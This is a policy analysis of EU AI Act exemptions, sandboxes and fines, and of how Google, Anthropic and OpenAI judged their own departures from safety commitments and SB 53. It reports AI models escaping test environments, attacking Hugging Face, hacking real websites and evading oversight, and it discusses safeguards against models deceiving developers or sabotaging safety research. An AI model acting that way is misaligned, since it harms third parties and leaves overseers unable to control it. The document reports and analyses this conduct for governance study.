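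The exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny* describes this as temporary testing outside the laboratory with human participants, and notes that the Act does not define real-world conditions in general terms. For example, a hospital might run a diagnostic system in "silent mode", where the system collects live data but shows doctors nothing. This may count as real-world testing if the hospital wants to know how well the system diagnoses patients, but perhaps not if it is only checking technical functions. The patients get the same care either way, so the distinction has little to do with the danger to them.

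Article 60 lets a developer test a high-risk system in real-world conditions before the system complies with all the rules for such systems. The developer must register the test and submit a plan to the national market surveillance authority, which enforces product rules. If the authority does not reply within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law requires an explicit decision. A test may last up to six months, and the developer can extend it by up to six more. Qualified people must oversee the test. Participants must normally give informed consent and may withdraw at any time.

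The developer must also make sure that people can reverse or disregard the system's decisions. This probably protects participants more than the time limit does. A recruiter can reconsider an applicant whom the test system wrongly rejected, whereas a shorter test only reduces the number of applicants at risk. Approval by silence is a weakness, because an understaffed authority may approve a dangerous plan without reading it.

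The 2026 amendments extended real-world testing to AI in more regulated products. Under a new Article 60a, member states may also allow it for cars, aircraft and machinery. The amended text in the Official Journal of the European Union keeps most of the conditions in Article 60 but omits the requirement that the AI's decisions be reversible. The omission is understandable because a collision can't be reversed. NHTSA addressed the same problem by limiting the speed of Zoox's cars, but Article 60a requires only a "high level of protection" and leaves the details to each member state.

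### Sandboxes and protection from fines

A regulatory sandbox is a controlled environment in which a developer tests a system for a limited time, under a plan agreed with the authorities. The amended Article 57 on EUR-Lex gives member states until August 2, 2027 to have at least one sandbox running, a year longer than the original Act allowed. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, may set up another for certain systems built on those models.

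A developer that keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith will not face administrative fines for breaching the Act. It remains liable for any damage to other people, and the authority can stop the test if the developer cannot adequately reduce a significant risk.

Utah suspends the rule for companies in its program, whereas in the EU the rule still applies and the developer only avoids the fine. In some countries, proof of a breach may therefore help someone injured by the test win compensation. The protection is also easier to lose, because a developer that ignores the plan can immediately be fined for the existing breach. A company can't use a sandbox to avoid fines for an ordinary commercial launch, because the sandbox is for the period before release.

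### Listed uses that pose no significant risk

From December 2027 the Act will treat a system as high-risk if it has one of the sensitive uses in Annex III, such as hiring, education or credit scoring. Article 6(3) makes an exception if the system poses no significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. To qualify, the system must do at least one of the following:

- perform a narrow procedural task
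- improve the result of work that a person has already completed
- detect departures from past patterns of decisions, without replacing human judgment
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. A program that scores job applicants therefore could not qualify for an exemption from the high-risk category, though one that converts résumés to a standard format could.

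The reasoning behind Article 6(3) is close to the inconsequentiality argument, but a developer whose system meets the article's conditions has not broken the high-risk requirements, because they never applied to that system. The exemption does not depend on the number of users. A program that scores applicants is high-risk even if only one small firm uses it, and a résumé converter can be exempt even with thousands of users. Human review counts only when it limits the system's influence on the decision, so a manager who approves every score without looking would not make the program exempt.

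Developers make this assessment themselves. Under Article 6(4), they must document it before release, register the system in an EU database and show the assessment to any authority that asks for it. The 2026 amendments shortened the registration form, so developers no longer have to summarize why their system qualifies or list the countries where they offer it. The public can still look up which condition a developer relies on, but not the developer's reasons. The change saves developers little work, because they must still write the full assessment, and it makes a bad assessment harder for outsiders to spot.

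An authority can reclassify a system and fine a developer that misclassified it to avoid the rules. The Commission has drafted guidelines on how to classify systems and took comments until June 23, 2026. According to Gowling WLG's *EU AI Act*, the final version will not be binding unless the EU's Court of Justice affirms it.

### A ban that depends on safeguards

In one case, the Act makes safeguards part of the definition of a breach. Since December 2, 2026, it has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. If the developer did not intend the system to generate such material, the ban applies only if this output is reasonably foreseeable and reproducible and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards.

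The Official Journal of the European Union lists usage restrictions, output filters and abuse detection as examples of safeguards. Under its standard, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the prohibited output or make it sufficiently unlikely. A developer of an ordinary image generator with good filters therefore complies, so there is no breach to excuse. But filters are no defense for a system whose purpose is to make prohibited images. An unfiltered tool with 50 subscribers is as illegal as one with millions, because having few customers does not meet the developer's duty to control what the system produces.

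### Equivalent solutions

European standards bodies write technical standards that developers can follow to show they comply with the Act. If suitable standards are missing, the Commission can adopt common specifications. Article 41(5) lets a developer depart from these specifications if it justifies that its own solution meets the Act's requirements "to a level at least equivalent".

This is an equivalent-safety argument about the method of compliance. Suppose a specification required developers of hiring software to check a sample of decisions every week. A developer could replace the weekly check with continuous monitoring that catches the same errors at least as quickly, but it could not drop the check on the grounds that its only customer hires ten people a year. The developer would not need to apply before making the substitution, as an employer seeking a variance from OSHA must.

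The 2026 amendments added an equivalence clause for AI in regulated products. Under Article 2(13), the Commission can limit some of the Act's high-risk requirements for a type of product if the law on that product protects people at least as well. It must specify these cases by August 2, 2027, and the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block its decision. Manufacturers cannot decide for themselves that the limits apply. The clause is stricter than OSHA's practice, which prefers the specific standard even when it is weaker.

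Developers of general-purpose models have more freedom. Under Articles 53(4) and 55(2), they can show compliance by following a code of practice or a European standard, or by demonstrating "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the Commission to assess. "Adequate" is a looser standard than "at least equivalent". The developer must still meet its duties under the Act, but need not match the code measure by measure.

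Signing a code does not guarantee compliance either. The amending regulation confirms that codes have "limited legal effect" and create no presumption that a signatory complies. It also ended the Commission's power to approve a code by a formal legal act, so the Commission now publishes an assessment of whether the code is adequate. (Article 53(4) still refers to an "approved" code.)

### Substitutes under the Code of Practice

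The Safety and Security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice covers models that pose systemic risk, meaning possible harm on a very large scale. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. Developers commit to the Code voluntarily, but the duties it helps them meet are binding.

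The Code lists security measures and lets a signatory replace one if the substitute achieves the same objective. For example, a developer that replaces a listed method of encrypting a model's parameters (the numbers that make up the trained model) would need a substitute that also protects them from theft. Limiting the model to trusted customers would not be enough, because the thief may not be a customer.

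A signatory does not need these measures if its model is less capable than one that anyone can already download. This inconsequentiality argument is fairly good, since a thief would gain little, but it depends on the developer measuring the model's capabilities properly.

A signatory can also skip the independent outside evaluation that the Code would otherwise require for a systemic risk if it shows that, for that risk, the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The earlier model's risk must be acceptable, and the signatory must know enough about how that model works and what protects it. The new model must not create materially different ways for harm to occur, must score no higher on relevant capability tests, within a negligible margin of error, and must have no other known difference that could be expected to raise the risk.

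Requiring an acceptable reference model prevents the mistake Ford made with its airbag inflators. Small increases in risk could still add up, as at Indian Point, if a developer compared each new model with the previous one.

### A model for 40 vetted companies

In a hypothetical example, a developer trains a model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations and offers it online to 40 companies in the EU. The developer has checked each company's identity, business and security. It has signed the Code, but it releases the model without an outside evaluation of the model's ability to help with cyberattacks, and it omits one of the listed security measures. It tells the Commission that neither omission matters because it knows all its customers.

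The model is on the EU market. The Commission's 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list API access as an example of placing a model on the market, and the Act sets no minimum number of customers. The release does not count as a private test if the companies are using the model in their business.

The small number of customers also does not remove the presumption of systemic risk. The Commission considers reach when deciding whether to designate a model trained with less computing power, and the Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access. A small customer base might therefore help such a model avoid designation. But the hypothetical model has already passed the computing threshold, so its developer would have to argue that its "specific characteristics" make it an exception, and the size of its customer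 base is hardly a characteristic of the model.

Vetting is still useful. The Code's examples of safety measures include limiting access to vetted users and expanding access gradually as the developer learns how people use the model. A developer that knows its customers can trace an attack to an account and close the account. But if 40 companies each give access to 500 employees, 20,000 people can use the model, and the developer has probably not vetted them.

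Vetting customers does not replace the missing evaluation, because the developer needs to know what the model can do before it can decide how carefully to vet. Under the Code, the developer may be able to skip the outside evaluation if the model is no more capable than an earlier safe one. A model that is clearly better at cyberattacks does not qualify for this exemption, regardless of how many customers have access.

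The developer would have somewhat more room to argue if it had not signed the Code. It could present its own tests and the restricted release as an alternative adequate means of compliance, and the Commission would have to assess the two together. But Article 55 itself requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including by adversarial testing (red-teaming), and no restriction on customers could remove that duty. The developer would also still need an adequate substitute for the missing security measure, because the Act separately requires cybersecurity protection.

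### The same model inside its developer

The developer might use the model only internally and never offer it to the 40 companies. Under the Commission's guidelines, the model still counts as placed on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. Otherwise, the duties on general-purpose models do not apply to it.

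| Internal use | Do the duties on general-purpose models apply? |
|---|---|
| Summarizing the company's own meeting notes | Probably not |
| Screening job applicants in Dublin | Yes, because it affects their rights |
| Answering customers' requests in a paid service | Yes, if the service depends on it |
| Writing code for the company's public chatbot | Unclear |
| Running experiments to design the next model | Probably not, unless a current product depends on them |

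The chatbot case is difficult because "essential" could mean two things. Human programmers could write the same code, so the developer might argue that the model is merely convenient. But if the company has come to rely on the model for most of its programming, it may be unable to maintain the chatbot without it.

The rules on AI systems apply separately. A developer that builds the model into an assistant for its staff in the EU has put a system into service for its own use, so the exclusion for testing no longer applies. The Act also excludes systems built and used for the "sole purpose" of scientific research, but an assistant that handles ordinary business as well would not qualify. An assistant that writes code would have to meet few requirements, while one that screens applicants would have to meet the full high-risk rules once they apply.

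This leaves a gap for the most capable models. A thief could steal a model that has no customers, and an AI agent could misuse its access to a company's computers before anyone outside the company knows the agent exists. The Act ties its requirements to the market partly because its legal basis is the EU's power to regulate the internal market. California's law, by contrast, expressly addresses some risks from internal use.

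The gap is narrower when a developer plans to release a model. The European Commission requires developers to notify it when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so it can learn of a model before anyone outside the company uses it. Signatories of the Code also agree to assess risks throughout a model's life, including before release. A developer that never intends to offer a model in the EU has much less to report.

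### How controls affect a fine

Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines for developers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is €15 million for a developer with a turnover below €500 million, while one with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million. The Commission can fine developers only for intentional or negligent violations.

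When setting a fine, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach and keep the amount proportionate. The hypothetical developer's vetting could help it most at this stage. The Commission could reasonably treat a release to 40 known companies as less serious than the same release to the public, and a developer that can quickly withdraw access can also shorten the breach. Omitting the evaluation would still be unlawful, and the Commission could still order the developer to carry it out.

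The Act is more explicit about AI systems. Under Article 99(7), authorities setting a fine are to consider the number of people affected, the damage they suffered, the operator's technical and organizational measures, and anything it did to reduce the harm. The small size of a trial can therefore affect the size of the fine, but not whether the system is high-risk. This distinction is sensible because a fine responds to past events, while the requirements are also meant to prevent future harm.

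The Commission must also take into account a developer's commitments under a code of practice. The Act does not specify whether these commitments should raise or lower the fine. A developer that followed most of the Code would expect some credit, but the Commission might see a knowingly broken commitment as evidence of intent.

A developer can sometimes avoid a fine by offering new controls. If it proposes measures to reduce a systemic risk during its talks with the Commission, the Commission can make those measures binding and close the matter. The 2026 amendments give the AI Office a similar power over the AI systems it supervises. The Office must reject an offer that cannot ensure effective compliance, and it can reopen the case if the company breaks its commitments. A company can also be fined for breaking a binding commitment. This comes close to excusing the original non-compliance,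 but the authority gains a safety requirement it can enforce.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate models, require corrective measures and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). In extreme cases it can restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, in which it discusses a developer's practices and suggests improvements.

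The European Commission sent its first formal requests for information in August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to August 29, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives August 24. One set covered safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release, and its recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal dialogues.

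Mätzler reports that the AI Office titled its letters "Simple request for information". The amended Act allows companies to ignore a simple request about AI systems, although they can be fined for a misleading answer. Article 101 makes no such allowance for general-purpose models, so a developer that ignored the letter because of its title would take a considerable risk.

The Commission has also asked about incidents during testing. In September, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), citing the German technology site Heise, reported that the Commission had sent formal requests to several companies after models broke out of their test environments. In some of the incidents, OpenAI models used websites or communication channels against internal rules. A Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control. In November, *The EU AI Act Newsletter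 #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

These inquiries do not establish that any company broke the Act, but they suggest that a developer cannot expect the Commission to ignore an incident just because it happened during a test. If one leads to a formal decision, the Commission may have to explain to what extent the Act's duties apply before a developer releases a model.

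According to etailment, the Commission is building secure environments in which to test advanced models itself, and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. It could use them to check a developer's claims about a model's capabilities. To judge a restricted release, it would also need to examine how the developer chooses customers and how quickly it can cut off their access.

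## Google and Anthropic: developers judging their own departures

Under the EU AI Act, the Commission can check a developer's claim that it meets its duties by other means, but nobody has that power over a purely voluntary promise. When Google and Anthropic faced questions about whether they had kept their voluntary promises, each company decided for itself what its promise required and how much any shortfall mattered.

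Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 without a model card, the document that summarizes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google explained that the release was "experimental", although anyone could use the model. Anthropic reported in October 2024 that it had missed parts of its own safety policy, and judged the risk minimal. In August 2026 it disclosed a much larger lapse, in which about 50,000 contractors had been able to use its models for 11 months without the filters meant to block help with biological weapons.

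### An experimental model for everyone

Kavukcuoglu's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) introduced the model on March 25 as Google's "most intelligent" and called the first version Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental. According to *Google DeepMind's Broken Promises*, a timeline by the activist group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch on April 3 that the company had not published a model card because it considered the release experimental.

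The "experimental" label did not limit who could use the model. Google wrote in *The latest AI news we announced in March* that it had made the model available to all Gemini users, and invited readers to try it. PauseAI adds that access was free. By contrast, when Zoox demonstrated its robotaxi, it could at first run only 50 cars on listed roads. The label may warn users that a model makes mistakes, but it does not protect third parties from people who misuse the model.

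Google's explanation was closest to a non-applicability argument. If the promise to publish safety information covered only finished products, Google had not yet broken it. But this reading would make the promise weak, because a developer can call a model experimental for as long as it likes while millions of people use it. The EU's rules avoid this problem by applying a different test, which is whether a developer has supplied the model in the course of business, even for free.

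### What Google had promised

Google signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit hosted by the UK and South Korea. According to Fortune (2025), the signatories promised to "publicly report" their models' capabilities and risk assessments, and to disclose whether outside bodies, such as government AI safety institutes, had taken part in testing. Critics cited similar promises Google made to the US government in July 2023.

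Google published a six-page model card about three weeks after the release. Kahn and Nolan (2025) reported on April 17 that one AI governance expert called it "meager" and "worrisome". Google told them that any suggestion it had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate", and promised a more detailed technical report when it made the final version of the model family fully available.

On August 29, 60 UK lawmakers accused Google DeepMind, the company's AI division, of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". In an open letter that PauseAI published, they complained that the model card had no substantive detail about outside evaluations and criticized Google for refusing to confirm whether the UK's AI Security Institute had tested the model. Google DeepMind told Fortune that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the institute and other outside testers had checked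 Gemini 2.5.

This reply mostly answered a different complaint, because a company can test a model thoroughly and still break a promise to tell the public about the tests. The timing of the tests also weakens the reply. Google gave the institute the model only after releasing it, so the institute's findings could have led to later fixes but could not have affected the decision to release.

The lawmakers' case was weaker on when the model card was published. A promise to report publicly does not necessarily mean reporting on launch day, and in their letter the lawmakers asked Google to set a specific timeline for future releases, according to TIME. Google had less excuse for its silence about outside testing. It could have said in one sentence in April that the UK institute was involved, but it was still refusing to confirm this when the lawmakers wrote in August.

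Google could have reasonably argued that the missing model card was inconsequential, since there is no sign that it hurt anyone and publishing a document does not change how a model behaves. But a model card lets outsiders look for problems the developer has missed or underrated, and they could not do so during the three weeks when many people were first trying the model.

Des Browne, a former defence secretary who signed the letter, warned of a "dangerous race" if leading companies treated such commitments as optional. OpenAI also published late. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, noted that OpenAI had launched its Deep Research tool without a safety report, though the company gave the newsletter some information when asked. No regulator could decide whether either company had done enough.

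### Anthropic's four departures in 2024

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, sets out how the company will test its models for catastrophic risks and protect against them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

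When Anthropic replaced that version in October 2024, it also reviewed its first year under the policy. Anthropic (2026) lists four instances in which it "fell short of meeting the full letter" of the requirements.

| Departure | Anthropic's reason | Its response |
|---|---|---|
| Finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline | The extra time produced better tests | Extended the interval to six months |
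| Replaced placeholder tests of a model's autonomy, possibly without a required policy update | The new tests were a stronger measure of the same ability | Removed the ambiguity about updates |
| Left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some tests | The risk of seriously underestimating the models was low | Began tracking such gaps |
| Did not design the tests in one domain to establish a sixfold safety margin | Nobody could yet predict the margin with confidence | Replaced the figure with informal estimates |

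Anthropic concluded that all four departures posed minimal risk, without relying on any limit on who used its models. It argued, in effect, that for the first two it had done something at least as good as the policy required, and that for the other two the shortfall made little difference.

The late tests are the easiest to excuse. A three-day delay would matter only if a model had become dangerous just before the deadline, and it resembles OSHA's ladder with rungs an inch too far apart. Omitting techniques from the tests is more serious. The omitted techniques included chain-of-thought prompting, which has the model reason step by step, and best-of-N, which takes the best of several answers. Without them, a tester may underestimate what a determined user could get from the model, and Anthropic used these tests to decide how much protection its models needed.

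Anthropic wrote in its announcement that standard techniques might have produced "slightly better model performance". If the company had rerun the affected tests with those techniques and published both sets of scores, the results would have been much better evidence than its belief that the risk was low.

The sixfold margin was meant to keep models safely below a dangerous level of ability as Anthropic scaled them up. The requirement was probably unrealistic if no test could measure that margin reliably, but that is not evidence that the margin existed. Instead of measuring it, Anthropic relied on its observation that abilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale.

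Anthropic carried out the review itself and named no outside reviewer. An OSHA inspector decides whether an employer's violation is trivial, but Anthropic made that judgment about its own departures. It deserves some credit for disclosing them, since outsiders would probably never have learned otherwise that a round of tests was three days late. Still, it dealt with three of the four departures by changing or clarifying the policy. US agencies also revise rules that prove impractical, but they normally have to take public comments first.

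### How the policy treats departures in 2026

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, has looser requirements for safeguards and more detailed ones for disclosure. The company now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" unilaterally. It also publishes safety goals it calls "not hard commitments". Because Anthropic now has fewer firm commitments to break, a short list of departures is weaker evidence of safety than it was under the first version.

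Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report describing its models' risks and the safeguards in place. It promises either to keep to those safeguards or to "track and report noteworthy changes and deviations". It also promises to try hard to ensure that lasting changes do not significantly increase risk, but it does not promise this for temporary changes. A report may describe the situation as it stood up to 30 days before publication, so if a deviation begins just after that date, the public may not learn of it for about seven months.

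Staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously, and Anthropic must investigate promptly. If it confirms a breach that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly notify its board, but telling the public is optional. About once a year, an outside firm reviews whether Anthropic followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the Responsible Scaling Policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. They also propose changes to the policy, which the board must approve. They must consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. All of these people have a formal role at Anthropic.

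Anthropic can also avoid a departure by changing a threshold before having to act on it. The policy's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons once covered AI that could "significantly help" people trying to make them. Since May 2026, it has covered only AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic reported that its models may significantly help such people but do not meet the new threshold.

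Anthropic said the new wording better matches the danger it is worried about. That may be true, since "significantly help" is vague enough to cover a good textbook. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi (2026) accepts that the main danger is a model substituting for experts, but worries that Anthropic will overlook other dangers. He also predicts that leading developers will change or otherwise get around a threshold whenever a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless. The new wording would be easier to trust if Anthropic had settled it well before its models came close to the threshold.

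### Fifty thousand contractors without filters

In 2024 Anthropic changed its policy so that the safeguards on its more dangerous models could depend on who was using the models. Safeguards for general release had to withstand intensive attempts to break them, while internal use, safety testing and use by "sufficiently trusted users" would instead require a combination of access controls and monitoring. Anthropic planned to vet outside partners, and called this vetting a "compensating control" when a partner needed weaker filters.

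This is a carveout based on a deployment control, and it is sensible in principle. A scientist can't test a model's knowledge of dangerous viruses if a filter blocks every answer. But the people who get this access must be trustworthy, and somebody must be able to see what they do with it.

Neither condition held on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate their answers. From May 2025 to April 2026, a software flag meant only for internal use turned off the filters for all traffic there, along with the logging, so Anthropic's reviewers never saw the conversations that would normally have raised an alarm. Many of the outside vendors that vetted the contractors could not have screened out even the less capable kind of attacker that Anthropic plans for.

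The Next Web reports that the contractors generated around 133 million exchanges. This arrangement does not appear to have met the 2024 standard, which applied until Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Like Google's "experimental" label, the "internal use" flag implied a narrower audience than the real one.

Fifty thousand people is a poor measure of the danger, even though it is a small number compared with the users of a public chatbot. A biological weapon would threaten people who had never used the model, and an attacker could seek out the unfiltered route. Anthropic admitted that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough to gain unfiltered access.

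Anthropic had one of its models check every message the contractors had sent for misuse of the gap. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the other 62, along with 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a few conversations whose content could have both harmful and legitimate uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

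The 62 transcripts are reassuring, but the sample of 30 is less so. A clean random sample of that size gives 95% confidence only that fewer than 35 of the 378 transcripts are concerning. Anthropic itself said that a red-teaming job was a plausible way in for an attacker, whose requests would have looked much like the assigned work. Staff could have read all 378 transcripts with a small fraction of the effort that went into screening 133 million exchanges.

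Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short. The commentary by thezvi disputes this reasoning, because someone stuck on a single step may need only one good answer. But Anthropic also concluded that there was now "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

Anthropic had published its first Risk Report in February 2026, while the filters were still off, without considering these platforms as a source of risk. It has since changed its rating of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". The February report may have been carefully reasoned, but its writers did not know about the departure and so could not judge it.

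### Mythos Preview and the limits of restricted access

A few contractors working for data-labeling vendors also got around the limits on Claude Mythos Preview, a highly capable model that Anthropic released in 2026 with restricted access. They exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a code that gives software access to a model, and used it for work outside their assignments. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological weapons.

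Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April, contained the access within 90 minutes and closed the route the same day. According to The Next Web, nobody took the model's parameters or reached customer data.

Giving selected users a model with fewer filters does not necessarily break Anthropic's policy, which lists exemptions for trusted users among its protections. But access controls must then prevent the misuse that the missing filters would have blocked, so there may be little to stop someone who gets past those controls. Zoox's conditions had a similar weakness when its software failed to recognize smoke that its cars were required to avoid.

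The response was much better than on the feedback platforms. Anthropic reviewed the logs of the unauthorized conversations and judged the risk low. In a commentary, thezvi agrees that the contractors were unlikely to have been working on biological weapons, but considers distillation, which is using a model's answers to train a copy, a greater danger. The copy could have many of the original's dangerous abilities without its filters.

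Anthropic uses another model, which it calls Model 2, only inside the company. Model 2 is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, which came after Mythos Preview, but The Next Web reports that it has not gone through the full set of tests Anthropic runs before a release. Keeping the model inside the company makes public misuse much less likely, but it gives less protection against a model that acts against its developer's wishes. In its policy, Anthropic identifies AI companies themselves as the most likely place for that danger in the near term, because a model there could interfere with the training of its successors.

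### What outside reviewers could see

METR, which evaluates AI models, has examined parts of both Risk Reports. To review the February report's section on automated AI research, it used a draft of Anthropic's internal review, answers to more than two dozen questions, and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version.

The August review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), drew on less evidence. The reviewers relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their work "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could veto the review or remove any part of it, though it removed nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. They expected future reviews to have different terms.

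Anthropic's policy has stricter rules for a full external review, including that reviewers must be free to publish their concerns as long as they protect confidential information. But Anthropic has to commission one only if a heavily redacted report covers a model that can automate AI research, or if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one. The Trust did not ask in August. The METR review covered only misalignment, the danger that a model pursues goals its developer did not intend, while both contractor incidents were in the section on biological and chemical weapons.

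Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes another review of the misalignment section, by Claude. Anthropic gave Claude access to internal messages, documents and code, and the review took 24 minutes. Claude found the section largely faithful to the record but criticized one part as "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also objected that Anthropic had removed an important incident. Anthropic published these criticisms and called them fair. The criticisms are useful leads for a human reviewer, but Claude had a conflict of interest, and the public cannot check what it found in the company's files.

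Anthropic does not always judge itself leniently. It raised its misalignment risk rating from very low to low because of a series of incidents in cybersecurity tests, some of them its own, even though it thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. thezvi counts three incidents in which Anthropic's models hacked real websites.

In a letter, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticized how long Anthropic took to notice the incidents. The earliest happened in April 2026 and went undetected for about three months. Anthropic began reviewing its test transcripts on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure.

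## OpenAI: disputed safeguards, internal testing and California's lawsuit

A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise may face only criticism. But since January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has required the largest AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish.

OpenAI has since faced two disputes about its safeguards. In February, a watchdog group accused it of releasing a model without protections that its own framework required. OpenAI replied that the requirement did not apply to that model. In July, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped from an environment meant to be isolated and attacked another company, Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI over the attack on November 16, 2026, and no court has yet ruled on the state's claims.

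### How far SB 53 binds a developer

Descriptions of SB 53 differ on whether a developer must follow its framework or only publish it. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) emphasized the new "disclosure, reporting, and transparency obligations". A bill summary on the news site CalMatters lists duties to write, implement and publish a framework.

The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), goes further: a large developer must also "comply with" its framework. The penalty section, Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, lists failure to do so as a separate violation. SB 53 therefore turns a framework's commitments into safety requirements.

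SB 53 applies to companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Their frameworks must address catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with weapons such as biological ones, committing a cyberattack or similar crime without supervision, or evading control.

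California lets each developer decide which capabilities count as dangerous and what safeguards they require. A developer can also change its framework without approval, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days. Because it risks a penalty for each precise promise it breaks, a developer can reduce its exposure by writing a vague framework that requires little of it.

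SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about whether a large developer has followed its framework. It excuses a statement that the developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances. This defense covers only statements, so a developer that sincerely misreads its framework and omits a safeguard may be excused for announcing that it complied, but it has still failed to comply.

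SB 53 has no exception for minor violations. By contrast, NHTSA must excuse a carmaker whose noncompliance is inconsequential, and OSHA inspectors can record a trivial violation as de minimis. The penalty under SB 53 depends on "the severity of the violation" and cannot exceed $1 million per violation. Only the attorney general can sue to collect it, so a developer that finishes a round of tests three days late will probably face no action, but it has no legal right to an exemption. Limiting a model to a few users could make a violation less severe and reduce the penalty, but it would still be a violation.

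Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, they added the good-faith defense, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, and narrowed some types of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

### Internal use under SB 53

A developer that keeps a model inside the company escapes only some of these duties.

| Duty under SB 53 | Does it cover internal use? | Does it depend on actual harm? |
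|---|---|---|
| Follow the published framework | Yes | No |
| Avoid misleading statements | Yes | No |
| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use | Yes | No |
| Publish a safety report on a new model | No, only release to others | No |
| Report critical safety incidents | Yes | Yes, with one exception |

The framework must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the developer's oversight. A developer must also explain how it reviews its safeguards before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally". The summaries go to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, and the public cannot request them.

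SB 53's coverage of internal use makes it broader than the EU AI Act, which may impose no duties for a model that never leaves the company. But SB 53 does not define internal use. A programmer who writes code with an unreleased model is clearly using it, though it is less clear that a company "uses" a model when it tests what the model can do. OpenAI's incident in July happened during such a test.

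### Whether GPT-5.3-Codex needed more safeguards

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs computer code. OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, rates models by how much they could help cause serious harm. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI rated "High" for cybersecurity. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI promises in the framework not to release a High model until it has put safeguards in place.

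OpenAI said it had done so, listing safety training, automated monitoring, enforcement against misuse and "trusted access", which reserves some advanced abilities for approved users. In the *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the safety report that accompanied the model, OpenAI wrote that the High rating meant "activating the associated safeguards".

OpenAI's framework also calls for safeguards against misalignment, which are supposed to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that tracks AI companies' safety policies, said OpenAI did not appear to have implemented these safeguards and accused it of violating SB 53. Trusted access could not replace them, because vetting users helps to keep out people with bad intentions but does not stop a model from acting against the wishes of all its users.

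OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework. According to Fortune (2026), the company said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it has high cyber risk "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work for long periods without human help. OpenAI also admitted the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the system card.

OpenAI argued that its own rule did not cover this model. It did not claim that the missing safeguards were unimportant, or that trusted access and monitoring were equally good.

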